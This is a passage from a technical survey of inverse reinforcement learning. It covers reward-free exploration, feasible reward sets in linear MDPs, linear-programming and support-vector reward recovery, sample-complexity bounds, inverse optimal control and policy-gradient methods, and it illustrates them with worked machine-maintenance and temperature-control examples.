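for every action $a$ and every state and step that the expert visits. The left-hand side is the average Q-value of the expert's choice in the fitted model. An average can match the highest Q-value only if every action that contributes to it does, so the condition means that all the actions the expert sometimes takes are optimal. The true feasible set satisfies the same condition with the true dynamics $p$ in place of $\hat p$.

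### Exploring before any reward is named

The feasible set can contain rewards that favour very different behaviour. If the learner explored to find the best policy for one of them, it would collect little data about actions that are bad under that reward. The fitted model would then be unreliable for rewards under which those actions are good.

Reward-free exploration avoids this. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) define it in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* as a task in two phases. The learner first explores for as many episodes as it chooses, without seeing any reward. It is then given a reward and must return a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one for that reward, without exploring further. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must be able to do this for every admissible reward.

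Their method relies on a measure of how little the learner knows about a state-action pair with features $\phi$:

$$\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}.$$

For running the machine, the measure is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs at that step. It is 0.1 after 99 runs and 0.01 after 9,999. With richer features, the measure can be small even for a pair the learner has never tried, if it has tried others with similar features.

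To make the measure small everywhere, the learner uses an artificial reward. For each step of the episode in turn, it sets a reward of 1 for features with too little data and a smaller reward for features with more. It then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize this reward. The reward for a feature falls as data about it accumulate, so the learner moves on to features with less data.

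The method uses fewer episodes on features that are hard to reach. Suppose no policy can reach a certain group of features with probability above 1/8. Each sample from the group takes about eight episodes. But an error there affects at most one episode in eight, so the learner can tolerate an error eight times as large, which requires only 1/64 as many samples. Overall, the group needs about an eighth as many episodes as a group that the learner can always reach. Since the number of episodes keeps falling as features get harder to reach, the total stays close to the number needed for the easiest group.

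When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the method needs on the order of $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. According to Wagenmaker and colleagues, two methods from 2020 had bounds of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ (Wang and co-authors) and $d^3H^5/\epsilon^2$ (Zanette and co-authors). Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least a constant times $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case to find a near-optimal policy, even if it knows the reward from the start.

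In terms of $d$, preparing for all rewards therefore takes no more samples than preparing for one. In a finite MDP without useful features, by contrast, the number of samples is proportional to $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ for all rewards and $SA/\epsilon^2$ for one, ignoring the horizon.

The result depends on the dynamics being linear. Wang and co-authors also considered environments where only the optimal Q-values are linear in the features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) reports their proof that reward-free exploration in these environments can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$.

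### Why the returned set is close to the true one

A reward in the true feasible set is often missing from the returned set. Suppose the fitted model is correct except that it gives a working machine a 0.4 probability of breaking when run, instead of 0.6. Under the original reward, running in the first shift has a Q-value of 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.2 in the fitted model, while servicing has a Q-value of 1. The operator services the machine, which isn't optimal in the fitted model, so the algorithm discards the original reward.

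The proof shows that the algorithm keeps a similar reward instead. If we lower the reward for running in the first shift from 1 to 0.6, the Q-value of running in the fitted model becomes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the same as under the original reward in the true environment. The other Q-values do not change, so servicing is optimal again.

The same adjustment works in general. For any feasible reward $r$, let

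$$\hat r_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \big(p_h(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V^*_{h+1}(s'),$$

where $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest Q-value in state $s'$ under $r$ in the true environment. The added term makes up for the model's error about the future. Working backwards from the last step, we find that $\hat r$ has the same optimal Q-values in the fitted model as $r$ has in the true environment, for every state, action and step.

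The added term is linear in the features, so $\hat r$ is also a linear reward, as Lazzati and colleagues require in the published version of their paper. Its values may fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, so in the proof they drop the limit on the size of rewards and scale the distance between rewards instead.

Both sets consist of the rewards under which the expert's actions have the highest Q-values, and because the policy is known, both use the same actions in the same states. The reward $r$ meets this condition in the true environment. Since $\hat r$ has the same Q-values in the fitted model, it meets the condition there and belongs to the returned set. By the same argument in reverse, every reward in the returned set has a match in the true one.

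No other step needs the exact policy. Suppose the learner were given a wrong policy, in which the operator runs the machine in the first shift. It would keep only rewards that make running at least as good as servicing, so it would reject the adjusted reward, under which running is worth 0.8 and servicing is worth 1. More exploration would not help, because the error is in the policy, not the dynamics.

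The proof must still show that $r$ and $\hat r$ are close. In the example they differ by 0.4, which is the error of 0.2 in the probability of a breakdown times the difference of 2 between the values of a working and a broken machine. In general, the difference for a state-action pair is the model's error about the average value of the next state. This value depends on $r$, and the feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so the proof has to bound the error for all possible value functions at once.

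The linear structure makes this possible without counting states. Every value function that can arise has the form

$$V(s) = \max_a \,\langle \phi(s,a), w\rangle$$

for some list $w$ of $d$ weights of limited size. A finite grid of weight lists approximates all of these functions, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to $d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the learner wants its estimates to be accurate for every function on the grid, the number of samples it needs depends on this logarithm. Without features, a value function would be an arbitrary list of $S$ numbers, and $S$ would take the place of $d$.

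The resulting bound on the error for a pair with features $\phi$ is, up to a constant, $\beta\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, where

$$\beta = c H\sqrt{d \log(1+\tau) + \log(H/\delta)}$$

for some constant $c$. It covers both the noise in the sample and the small bias from the penalty. The distance between the two sets is then at most four times the largest expected sum of these errors that any policy can collect over an episode, with the error at each step capped at $H$. Reward-free exploration is designed to make this sum small. Lazzati and colleagues use the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues to bring it down to $\epsilon$, which gives the theorem.

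### How many episodes this takes

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it can still be enormous. Take $H = d = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and ignore constants and the logarithms that $\tilde{O}$ hides. The theorem then gives

$$\frac{10^5 \times 10 \times (10 + 3)}{0.01} \approx 1.3 \text{ billion}$$

episodes. The theorem also leaves out a term that appears in its proof and in the theorem by Wagenmaker and colleagues:

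$$\frac{H^6 d^{9/2}}{\epsilon}\,\log^4\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With the same values, this term comes to about 25 trillion episodes, nearly 20,000 times as many.

The omitted term grows only in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, so the other term overtakes it when $\epsilon$ is small enough. But with these values of $H$, $d$ and $\delta$, the two are equal only when $\epsilon$ is about 0.000005, and each is then about $5 \times 10^{17}$. At any accuracy a learner could reach in practice, the omitted term is much larger.

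The $d^{9/2}H^6/\epsilon$ term comes from the features that are hard to reach. The guarantee for the reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the artificial reward is useful only after a minimum number of episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, this minimum is of order $d^4H^3$ divided by the probability of reaching the features. The rarest features the method must consider have a probability of order $\epsilon/(H^2\sqrt d)$, which raises the minimum to $d^{9/2}H^5/\epsilon$. The learner explores each of the $H$ steps separately, which adds the last factor of $H$.

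Lazzati and colleagues also prove a bound of $H^6d^3\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ for the older exploration method of Wang and co-authors. Its leading term has higher powers of $H$ and $d$, but it comes to only about 300 billion episodes here. For comparison, the table includes RF-Express, an exploration algorithm that treats every state separately. Its bound of $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ is the best possible for finite MDPs, up to logarithmic factors.

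| Exploration method | Order of the bound | Episodes for $H=d=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, term in the theorem | $H^5d(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | 1.3 billion |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, omitted term | $H^6d^{9/2}\log^4\frac1\delta/\epsilon$ | 25 trillion |
| Wang and co-authors | $H^6d^3\log\frac1\delta/\epsilon^2$ | 300 billion |
| RF-Express, a million states and two actions | $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | 200 quadrillion |

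A simulator running a million episodes per second would take 22 minutes to run 1.3 billion episodes, three and a half days for 300 billion, and almost 300 days for 25 trillion. These episode counts are rough because they ignore constants. They are also worst-case upper bounds, so a particular environment may need far fewer.

These bounds give an idea of when the features are worth using. With two actions, treating states separately requires 300 billion episodes at about 1,200 states and 25 trillion at about 11,000. In environments with fewer states than this, independence from the number of states has little practical value, according to the bounds.

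### How much lower the cost could be

Some of this sample requirement probably comes from the current methods and proofs rather than the problem itself. Wagenmaker and colleagues do not believe the factor $H^5$ is optimal, and say they concentrated on the dependence on $d$.

Results for a single known reward show how much room for improvement there may be. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents an algorithm whose total loss relative to always acting optimally is of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ over $K$ episodes. The average loss per episode is $d\sqrt{H^3/K}$, which falls to $\epsilon$ after about $d^2H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, or 10 million with the values above. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) still cites $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ as the best possible leading rate in the worst case. But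 algorithms of this kind use the reward to decide where to explore, so they cannot simply replace reward-free exploration.

Reward-free methods have also improved. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) introduces a method that does not require a linear environment and whose artificial reward depends on the uncertainty of each past sample. In its experiments, adding information about variance made several existing methods more sample-efficient. Similar progress in linear MDPs could improve Algorithm 1, because its first line can use any method that bounds the accumulated error.

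No lower bound exists yet for inferring rewards in linear MDPs, and Lazzati and colleagues leave the question to future work. The bound of $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$, or a million episodes here, applies to finding a near-optimal policy.

### Knowing where the expert goes

Besides the policy, Algorithm 1 needs the set of states the expert visits at each step. This set depends on the true dynamics, which the learner is supposed to learn. Lazzati and colleagues include it because the expert's policy may not be well defined in states the expert never enters. In an infinite state space, the learner also needs every set that differs from this one only by states the expert has zero probability of visiting.

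In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues describe the assumption as knowledge of the policy at every state and step. This is not enough for a feasible set based on expected return, as a variation on the machine example shows. Suppose the operator's rule is to service the machine in the first shift, and in the second to run it if it works and service it if it is broken. Consider this reward:

- In the first shift, servicing has reward 1 and running has reward −1.
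- In the second shift, running a broken machine has reward 1, servicing a broken machine has reward −1, and both actions have reward 0 if the machine works.

If servicing a working machine never breaks it, the operator never encounters a broken one. Servicing first and running second gives a return of 1, while running in the first shift gives at most −1 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.4. The operator is therefore optimal, so the reward is feasible.

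Now suppose that servicing breaks a working machine once in a billion times. The operator then very rarely faces a broken machine in the second shift and takes the worse action. This puts the operator's return slightly below the best possible, so the reward is not feasible. To make it feasible, we would have to change the reward of at least one action on a broken machine by 1 or more. A policy that runs the machine first faces a broken machine in the second shift with probability 0.6, so the two feasible sets are at least 0.6 apart.

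The operator's policy is the same in both cases, and the learner knows all of it. To tell which feasible set is correct, the learner would have to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion, and we could make that event as rare as we like. So no fixed number of episodes is enough, and the learner must get the set of visited states from a source other than exploration.

One way to avoid the problem is to use Metelli and colleagues' definition, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state at every step. The matching argument then works as before, without information about which states the expert visits. However, the learner needs the expert's policy even in states the expert never visits, which is realistic for a policy given as a program but less so for one reconstructed from observations.

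### Testing one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues say that Algorithm 1 cannot be implemented in practice, for two reasons. The fitted dynamics put all their weight on single points, which causes difficulties when the state space is continuous. The output is also an infinite set of rewards, which is why they call the feasible set "a mere theoretical tool" in the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper contains no experiments.

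The feasible set is unwieldy in a large environment because its definition has a separate condition for every state that the expert visits. An infinite output need not be a problem, since the half-line $\theta \ge 0$ is also infinite and takes one inequality to write down. The weights on single points are a minor obstacle, because planning uses only averages over recorded transitions.

A learner can avoid these conditions by testing one candidate reward at a time. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits $d$ weights by least squares, so that $\langle \phi(s,a), w_h\rangle$ predicts the reward of each recorded action plus the value of the next state, which it takes to be the highest predicted Q-value there. This estimates the best possible return under the candidate. The learner then repeats the calculation, using the Q-value of the expert's action instead of the highest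 one, to estimate the expert's return.

The second calculation requires the expert's action only in the recorded states, and a learner who knows the policy can look it up without a query. The learner doesn't need to know which states the expert visits. If the policy is undefined in a recorded state because the expert never goes there, the learner can fill in any action in advance, because this doesn't change the expert's true return.

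The candidate reward passes if the expert's return is within some margin of the best possible return, where the margin allows for error in the model. With the fitted breakdown probability of 0.4, the original reward for the machine gives a best return of 1.2 and a return of 1 for the operator. The shortfall is 0.2 in the model but zero in the true environment, so a test with no margin would reject the correct reward. A reward of 1 for running in the first shift and 0 for everything else gives a best return of 1 and a return of 0 for the operator. This shortfall of 1 is far too large to pass.

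The same exploration data can be used to test every candidate reward. Lazzati and colleagues propose the CATY-IRL algorithm for experts whose policy is unknown. It uses the same exploration method and also tests one reward at a time, but it estimates the expert's return from demonstrations.

This kind of test does not help the learner decide which rewards to try. With $H = d = 10$, a linear reward has 100 coefficients, so trying just ten values for each would mean testing $10^{100}$ candidates.

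## Computing rewards when the known expert is optimal

A learner that knows both the expert's policy and the dynamics can compute a reward directly, which is useful because there are too many possible rewards to expect to find a good one by trial. The conditions for the expert to be optimal are then linear inequalities in the reward. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under such inequalities, finds a reward that satisfies them all.

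### One inequality per state and action

Ng and Russell consider an agent that acts forever instead of for $H$ steps. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The reward depends only on the state, so with $n$ states it is a list $R$ of $n$ numbers.

A learner who knows the policy and the dynamics can write down an $n \times n$ matrix $P_E$. Its row for state $s$ contains the probability of each next state when the expert acts in $s$. The matrix $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state.

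The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Songhwai Oh derive the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. The value $V$ of following the expert from each state satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_E V$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R.$$

The expert is optimal if it can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Such a deviation is worth $R + \gamma P_a V$, while following the policy is worth $R + \gamma P_E V$. The reward for the current state is the same on both sides, so only the next states matter, and the condition is $P_E V \ge P_a V$, or

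$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

for every action $a$. Each row is one inequality. The inequalities are linear in $R$ because the learner knows the policy, which makes $P_E$ a fixed table of numbers. With an unknown policy, the learner would have to find $P_E$ and $R$ together.

Take two states and two actions, stay and switch, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert goes to state 2 and remains there, so it switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. Then

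$$P_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_E)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the values are $V_1 = R_1 + 9R_2$ and $V_2 = 10R_2$. In both states, the expert's action leads to state 2 and the other action leads to state 1. Both inequalities therefore require $V_2 \ge V_1$, which simplifies to $R_2 \ge R_1$.

### Choosing one reward by its margin

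Many rewards satisfy this condition, including zero. To choose one, Ng and Russell favour rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin. Write $F_{s,a}$ for the row of $(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}$ that belongs to state $s$. Their linear programme is

$$\max_R \ \sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi^E(s)} F_{s,a} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R_s|$$

subject to $F_{s,a}R \ge 0$ for all $s$ and $a$, and $|R_s| \le R_{\max}$ for all $s$. The first sum adds up the margins over all states. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges $\lambda$ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, and so favours rewards that are zero in most states.

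In the two-state example, the margin is $R_2 - R_1$ in each state. With rewards between −1 and 1, the programme maximises

$$2(R_2 - R_1) - \lambda(|R_1| + |R_2|).$$

Lowering $R_1$ below zero or raising $R_2$ above zero adds 2 per unit to the objective, less a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the programme sets both rewards to their limits, $(-1, 1)$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it sets both to zero, which makes every policy optimal. The learner cannot tell from the expert's behaviour which $\lambda$ to use.

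With only two states, it doesn't matter which nonzero answer is chosen. Time in state 2 is worth more under any reward with $R_2 > R_1$, so all these rewards have the same optimal policies even if the dynamics change. With three states, the choice can matter. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is, and the expert always goes to state 3. The expert's policy is optimal if $R_3$ is at least as large as $R_1$ and $R_2$. The programme returns $(-1,-1,1)$ for $\lambda$ below 1.5, $(0,0,1)$ for $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 3, and zero for $\lambda$ above 3. If the expert's real reward is $(0.9,-1,1)$ and state 3 becomes unavailable, the expert would go to state 1, but an agent with either of the nonzero answers would be indifferent between states 1 and 2.

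This method also still depends on the number of states. With a million states and two actions, there are a million inequalities, each with up to a million coefficients. Ng and Russell's second algorithm can handle infinite state spaces because it writes the reward as a combination of given features, but it still requires the entire policy.

### When the learner estimates the dynamics

If the learner has only estimates of $P_E$ and $P_a$, it can compute estimates $\hat F_{s,a}$ and use them in the same programme. A reward that satisfies an inequality with nothing to spare in the estimated environment may then violate it in the real one. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the programme with

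$$\min_R \ \sum_s |R_s| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat F_{s,a} R \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a \ne \pi^E(s).$$

This has the form of an L1-regularised support-vector machine, a method that separates points, here the lists $\hat F_{s,a}$, by a plane with a margin. The new constraint excludes the zero reward, and there is no $\lambda$ to choose. In the two-state example, with exact dynamics, the constraint is $R_2 - R_1 \ge 1$. The smallest possible sum of absolute values is 1, and several rewards achieve it, such as $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$.

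The method works only if some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays in its current state. This is optimal in state 1 only if $R_1 \ge R_2$ and in state 2 only if $R_2 \ge R_1$. The two rewards must be equal, so no reward satisfies the new constraints. Ng and Russell's programme returns zero for this expert.

Komanduru and Honorio call a problem $\beta$-strictly separable if some reward $R^*$, scaled so that $\sum_s |R^*_s| = 1$, gives the expert a margin of at least $\beta$ in every state. In the first two-state example, $\beta$ can be as large as 1. The largest possible $\beta$ is much smaller if the actions have similar effects. If the expert's action leads to state 2 with probability 0.51 from either state, and the alternative with probability 0.50, the margin is $0.01(R_2 - R_1)$ and $\beta$ can be at most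 0.01.

The learner has to estimate each entry of $F_{s,a}$ to within $\beta/2$. To see why this is accurate enough, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any entry. In the estimated environment, $R^*$ still has a margin of at least $\beta - \varepsilon$. Dividing it by $\beta - \varepsilon$ gives a reward that satisfies the programme's constraints and whose absolute values add up to $1/(\beta - \varepsilon)$. The returned reward $\hat R$ has the smallest possible sum, so its sum is no larger. In the real environment, its margin is therefore at least

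$$1 - \varepsilon \sum_s |\hat R_s| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta - \varepsilon},$$

which is at least zero when $\varepsilon \le \beta/2$. The left-hand side is also useful to a learner who doesn't know $\beta$. It can compute a bound on $\varepsilon$ from its sample size and check afterwards whether the answer is safe.

With $k$ actions, the resulting theorem guarantees a correct reward with probability at least $1-\delta$ from

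$$m \ge 64\,\log\Big(\frac{4nk}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{C^2}{\alpha\beta^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \gamma(n-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

samples. Here $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the starting state, and $C$ reflects how errors in the transition probabilities add up over future steps. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as $O(n^2\log(nk))$, with a factor of $1/\beta^2$. That summary treats $\alpha$ as a constant. But the probabilities of the $n$ states add up to 1, so $\alpha$ can be no larger than $1/n$, and the bound as written grows at least as fast as $n^3\log(nk)$.

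The simulations used random problems with either 5 states and 5 actions or 7 states and 7 actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and $\beta$ of about 0.0032. The support-vector method found a correct reward in almost all of the 30 trials of each kind once the number of samples was of order $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$, which is about 8 million for 5 states if constants are ignored. With its constants, the theorem requires at least 710 million for $\delta = 0.05$. Ng and Russell's programme did much worse with the same estimates. One likely reason is that it adds up the margins, so a larger margin in one state can make up for a margin of zero in another.

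A discount factor of 0.1 makes the problem unusually easy, because a reward one step ahead counts only a tenth as much as an immediate one. With 5 states, raising the discount factor to 0.9 at the same $\beta$ multiplies the bound by about 70,000.

### How many samples any method needs

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Komanduru and Honorio construct a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to a uniformly random state in every problem. The other action has slightly different transition probabilities in each problem, and each problem has its own reward that makes the expert optimal in that problem but in none of the others. A learner that cannot tell the problems apart will therefore often return a wrong reward. Komanduru and Honorio show that with fewer than about $n\log n$ samples, any learner misidentifies the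 problem at least half the time.

The upper bound is much larger than this, because it grows with $1/\beta^2$ as well as $n^2\log(nk)$. In the family of problems used to prove the lower bound, $\beta$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1.5}$, so the factor $1/\beta^2$ multiplies the upper bound by about $n^3$, for a total of order $n^5\log n$. With 100 states, the lower bound is 47 samples, and the upper bound for the same problems is about 100 billion even without constants. So these two results leave the number of samples needed very uncertain.

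In simulations with 7 states, Komanduru and Honorio tested five methods, including their own and Ng and Russell's. Each succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound of about 370. They improved only with far more samples.

### Continuous states

A matrix with one row per state is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, assume that the learner knows the policy exactly and can sample transitions from any state. The state is a number between −1 and 1. They write the density of the next state as

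$$P_a(s' \mid s) = \sum_{i,j} \phi_i(s')\, Z^{(a)}_{ij}\, \phi_j(s),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are fixed functions such as sines and cosines. The matrix $Z^{(a)}$ contains the unknown coefficients. If $k$ functions are enough, the environment is a linear MDP with $k$ features for each action.

To estimate the coefficients, the learner draws states uniformly at random, takes action $a$ in each and records the next state. Because the functions $\phi_i$ are orthonormal (each has length 1 and different ones are perpendicular), the average of $\phi_i(s')\phi_j(s)$ over the sample, multiplied by the interval's length of 2, estimates $Z^{(a)}_{ij}$. The error in the estimated matrix is the largest sum of absolute errors in any row. With 15 functions and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires about 1.6 million transitions per action for an error of at most 0.2, provided the omitted functions contribute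 no more than 0.1.

The learner then solves the same kind of linear programme as before, with the reward's coefficients as unknowns. Because there are infinitely many states, it requires a margin of at least 1 only on a grid of them. If the margin changes slowly enough with the state, it stays positive between the grid points. When the separability and smoothness conditions hold, the returned reward makes the expert optimal everywhere with high probability. The number of samples needed is of order $k^2\log(k/\delta)$, with a factor that grows as the margin shrinks.

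The theorem requires the absolute values in each row of $Z^{(a)}$ to add up to less than $1/(2\gamma)$, which is more restrictive than it looks. The usual orthonormal families include a constant function. Because probabilities integrate to 1, the row for that function adds up to exactly 1, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one half. With these families, the proof therefore covers only quite short-sighted experts. Dexter and colleagues ran an experiment well outside this range, with $\gamma = 0.7$ and a row sum of 1.45. The failure rate still fell with the sample size as the theorem predicts, so the method may work more widely than the proof shows.

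The smoothness conditions also restrict the policy. To simplify the problem, Dexter and colleagues use the label $a_1$ for whichever action the expert takes in each state. This only renames the actions in a finite environment, but in a continuous one the effect of $a_1$ must then change smoothly with the state. An operator who switches from running to servicing at a threshold violates this requirement, so the guarantee for sines and cosines does not apply. Such an operator also violates the smooth-expert assumption that reduces the number of queries.

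The computation required by the general method grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 40 points per dimension has about 4 billion points in six dimensions. Dexter and colleagues avoid this only when the state splits into small parts that evolve independently under each action. The learner can then solve each part separately and add up the rewards.

### Linear control

Engineers who design controllers for systems with continuous states have their own version of the inverse problem, called inverse optimal control. Levine and Koltun (2012) treat the term as another name for inverse reinforcement learning in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a known linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. A cost is a negative reward, and a quadratic cost grows with the square of each deviation and each correction.

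Suppose a machine's temperature differs from its target by $x$ degrees, and the controller applies a correction $u$, so the next deviation is $x' = x + u$. The controller always uses $u = -0.5x$, which removes half the deviation at each step. The number 0.5 is called the feedback gain. The total cost is the sum of $qx^2 + u^2$ over all future steps, without discounting. The learner's task is to find the state cost $q$.

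The total future cost from a deviation $x$ has the form $px^2$ for some number $p$. An optimal correction minimises $u^2 + p(x+u)^2$, which gives

$$u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x.$$

This matches the controller's gain of 0.5 only if $p = 1$. The cost from $x$ must also equal the cost of the current step plus the cost from the next state. Since $u = -0.5x$ and $x' = 0.5x$, this requires

$$1 = q + 0.25 + 0.25,$$

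so $q$ is exactly 0.5.

The answer is a single number for two reasons. First, a controller can vary its correction continuously, so an optimal correction must be better than slightly larger and slightly smaller ones. This gives an equation, whereas a choice between two actions gives only an inequality. Second, we fixed the form of the cost and set the control cost to 1. Without a fixed control cost, the learner could find only the ratio between the two costs. If the cost could also include a term in $xu$, the answer would not be unique, because the controller is also optimal for $0.5x^2 + 0.8u^2 - 0.4xu$. This cost differs from the original by $0.2(x^2 - x'^2)$ at each step, and these differences sum to $0.2$ times the square of the initial deviation for any controller that brings the deviation to zero.

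In general, a gain $K$ between 0 and 1 implies

$$q = \frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

A gain between 1 and 2 also brings the temperature to its target, but it overshoots at every step. With $K = 1.5$, the controller applies a correction of −15 to a deviation of 10 degrees, which leaves a deviation of −5. A correction of −10 would have been smaller and left no deviation, so no non-negative state cost makes this controller optimal. The answer to Kalman's question is therefore no for some controllers that work.

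Although there are infinitely many temperatures, a single number, the gain, determines the policy. A learner who knows that the controller is linear can find the gain from one exact observation with a nonzero deviation. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for expert queries, which relies on experts whose actions can differ arbitrarily from state to state. Small errors in a gain near 0.5 change the state cost only slightly, since a gain of 0.49 gives a state cost of 0.47 and a gain of 0.51 gives 0.53. The result becomes sensitive only near 1, where a gain of 0.98 gives a state cost of 48 and a gain of 0.99 gives 98.

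The learner still has to know the dynamics. If each unit of correction moved the temperature by 1.2 degrees, the same gain would imply a state cost of 0.625. With more state variables, a known policy may also contain too few numbers to determine the cost. A linear policy that sets one control from ten state variables has 10 gains, but a general quadratic state cost has 55 coefficients.

### Finding rewards from the policy gradient

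The temperature example relied on a formula for the optimal controller, which most problems don't have. Other methods repeatedly solve for an optimal policy numerically. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) start from a candidate reward, compute its optimal Q-values, turn these into a policy and compare it with the expert's. They then adjust the reward to reduce the difference and solve the problem again.

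*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) finds a reward without solving for an optimal policy. It assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy as a differentiable function with parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient gives how fast the expected return changes with each parameter. If the expert's parameters are optimal and can vary in both directions, no small change can increase the return, so the gradient at those parameters is zero. The learner therefore looks for a reward that makes this gradient zero.

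The calculation is simple when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the gradient is then the same weighted sum of the features' gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \omega_i \nabla_\theta J_i = 0,$$

where $J_i$ is the expected total of feature $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its weight. Pirotta and Restelli require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward and fixes the scale.

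For the temperature controller, let the features be $-x^2$ and $-u^2$, and let the initial deviation be 1. With a gain of $K$, their totals are

$$J_1 = -\frac{1}{K(2-K)}, \qquad J_2 = -\frac{K}{2-K}.$$

At $K = 0.5$, the derivatives with respect to the gain are $16/9$ and $-8/9$. Increasing the gain slightly therefore reduces squared deviations twice as fast as it increases squared corrections. If the controller is optimal, the two weighted effects must cancel, so corrections must have twice the weight of deviations. The weights are 1/3 for deviations and 2/3 for corrections, the same ratio as a state cost of 0.5 and a control cost of 1.

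The learner estimates the gradients from recorded episodes of the expert. It uses the known policy to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the probability of the recorded actions, and combines this with the feature totals that followed. This requires demonstrations even though the policy is known, but it doesn't require a model of the dynamics unless the expert is deterministic. A deterministic expert never shows what happens after a slightly different action, so the learner then needs either a model or demonstrations with added noise.

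Pirotta and Restelli tested the method on linear control problems with up to 20 dimensions and a known policy. With good gradient estimates, it came close to the expert's weights from a few episodes. In two dimensions, estimators with a baseline, a correction that reduces noise, did better with 10 episodes than simple estimators did with 1,000. For linear rewards, they could solve for the weights directly, which took under 2 seconds for 1,000 episodes in five dimensions. A general-purpose optimiser took between 4 minutes and an hour.

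They also bound the error in the weights, using the ratio of the error in the gradients to a measure of how widely the features' gradients spread out. If the ratio is 0.1, the weights are off by at most about 0.1. If it reaches 1, the bound is no better than the largest possible distance between two sets of weights. Features with similar gradients are therefore hard to tell apart, even with accurate gradient estimates.

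If there are more features than policy parameters, many combinations of weights can make the gradient zero. This happens when $xu$ is added as a third feature to the temperature example, because the policy still has only one parameter. If no combination makes the gradient zero, the method returns the weights that make it smallest. Pirotta and Restelli warn that the result is unreliable unless the smallest gradient is close to zero, and that how close it must be depends on the problem.

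A zero gradient also does not guarantee that the expert is optimal. Suppose an agent chooses a number $u$, and the two features are its squared distances from 1 and from −1. With a weight of 1/2 on each, the reward is $u^2 + 1$. The gradient is zero at $u = 0$, but this is the worst choice. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) add a second-order criterion, based on the curvature of the return. Among the rewards that make the gradient zero, they look for the one that most penalises deviations from the expert's policy. Their method also constructs the reward features, so the learner does not have to guess them.

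The gradient can be informative even before an agent is optimal. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from the sequence of policies an agent goes through while learning. They assume that the agent changes its parameters in the direction of the gradient, so the differences between successive policies carry information about the gradient and can be used to look for a reward that would have produced them.

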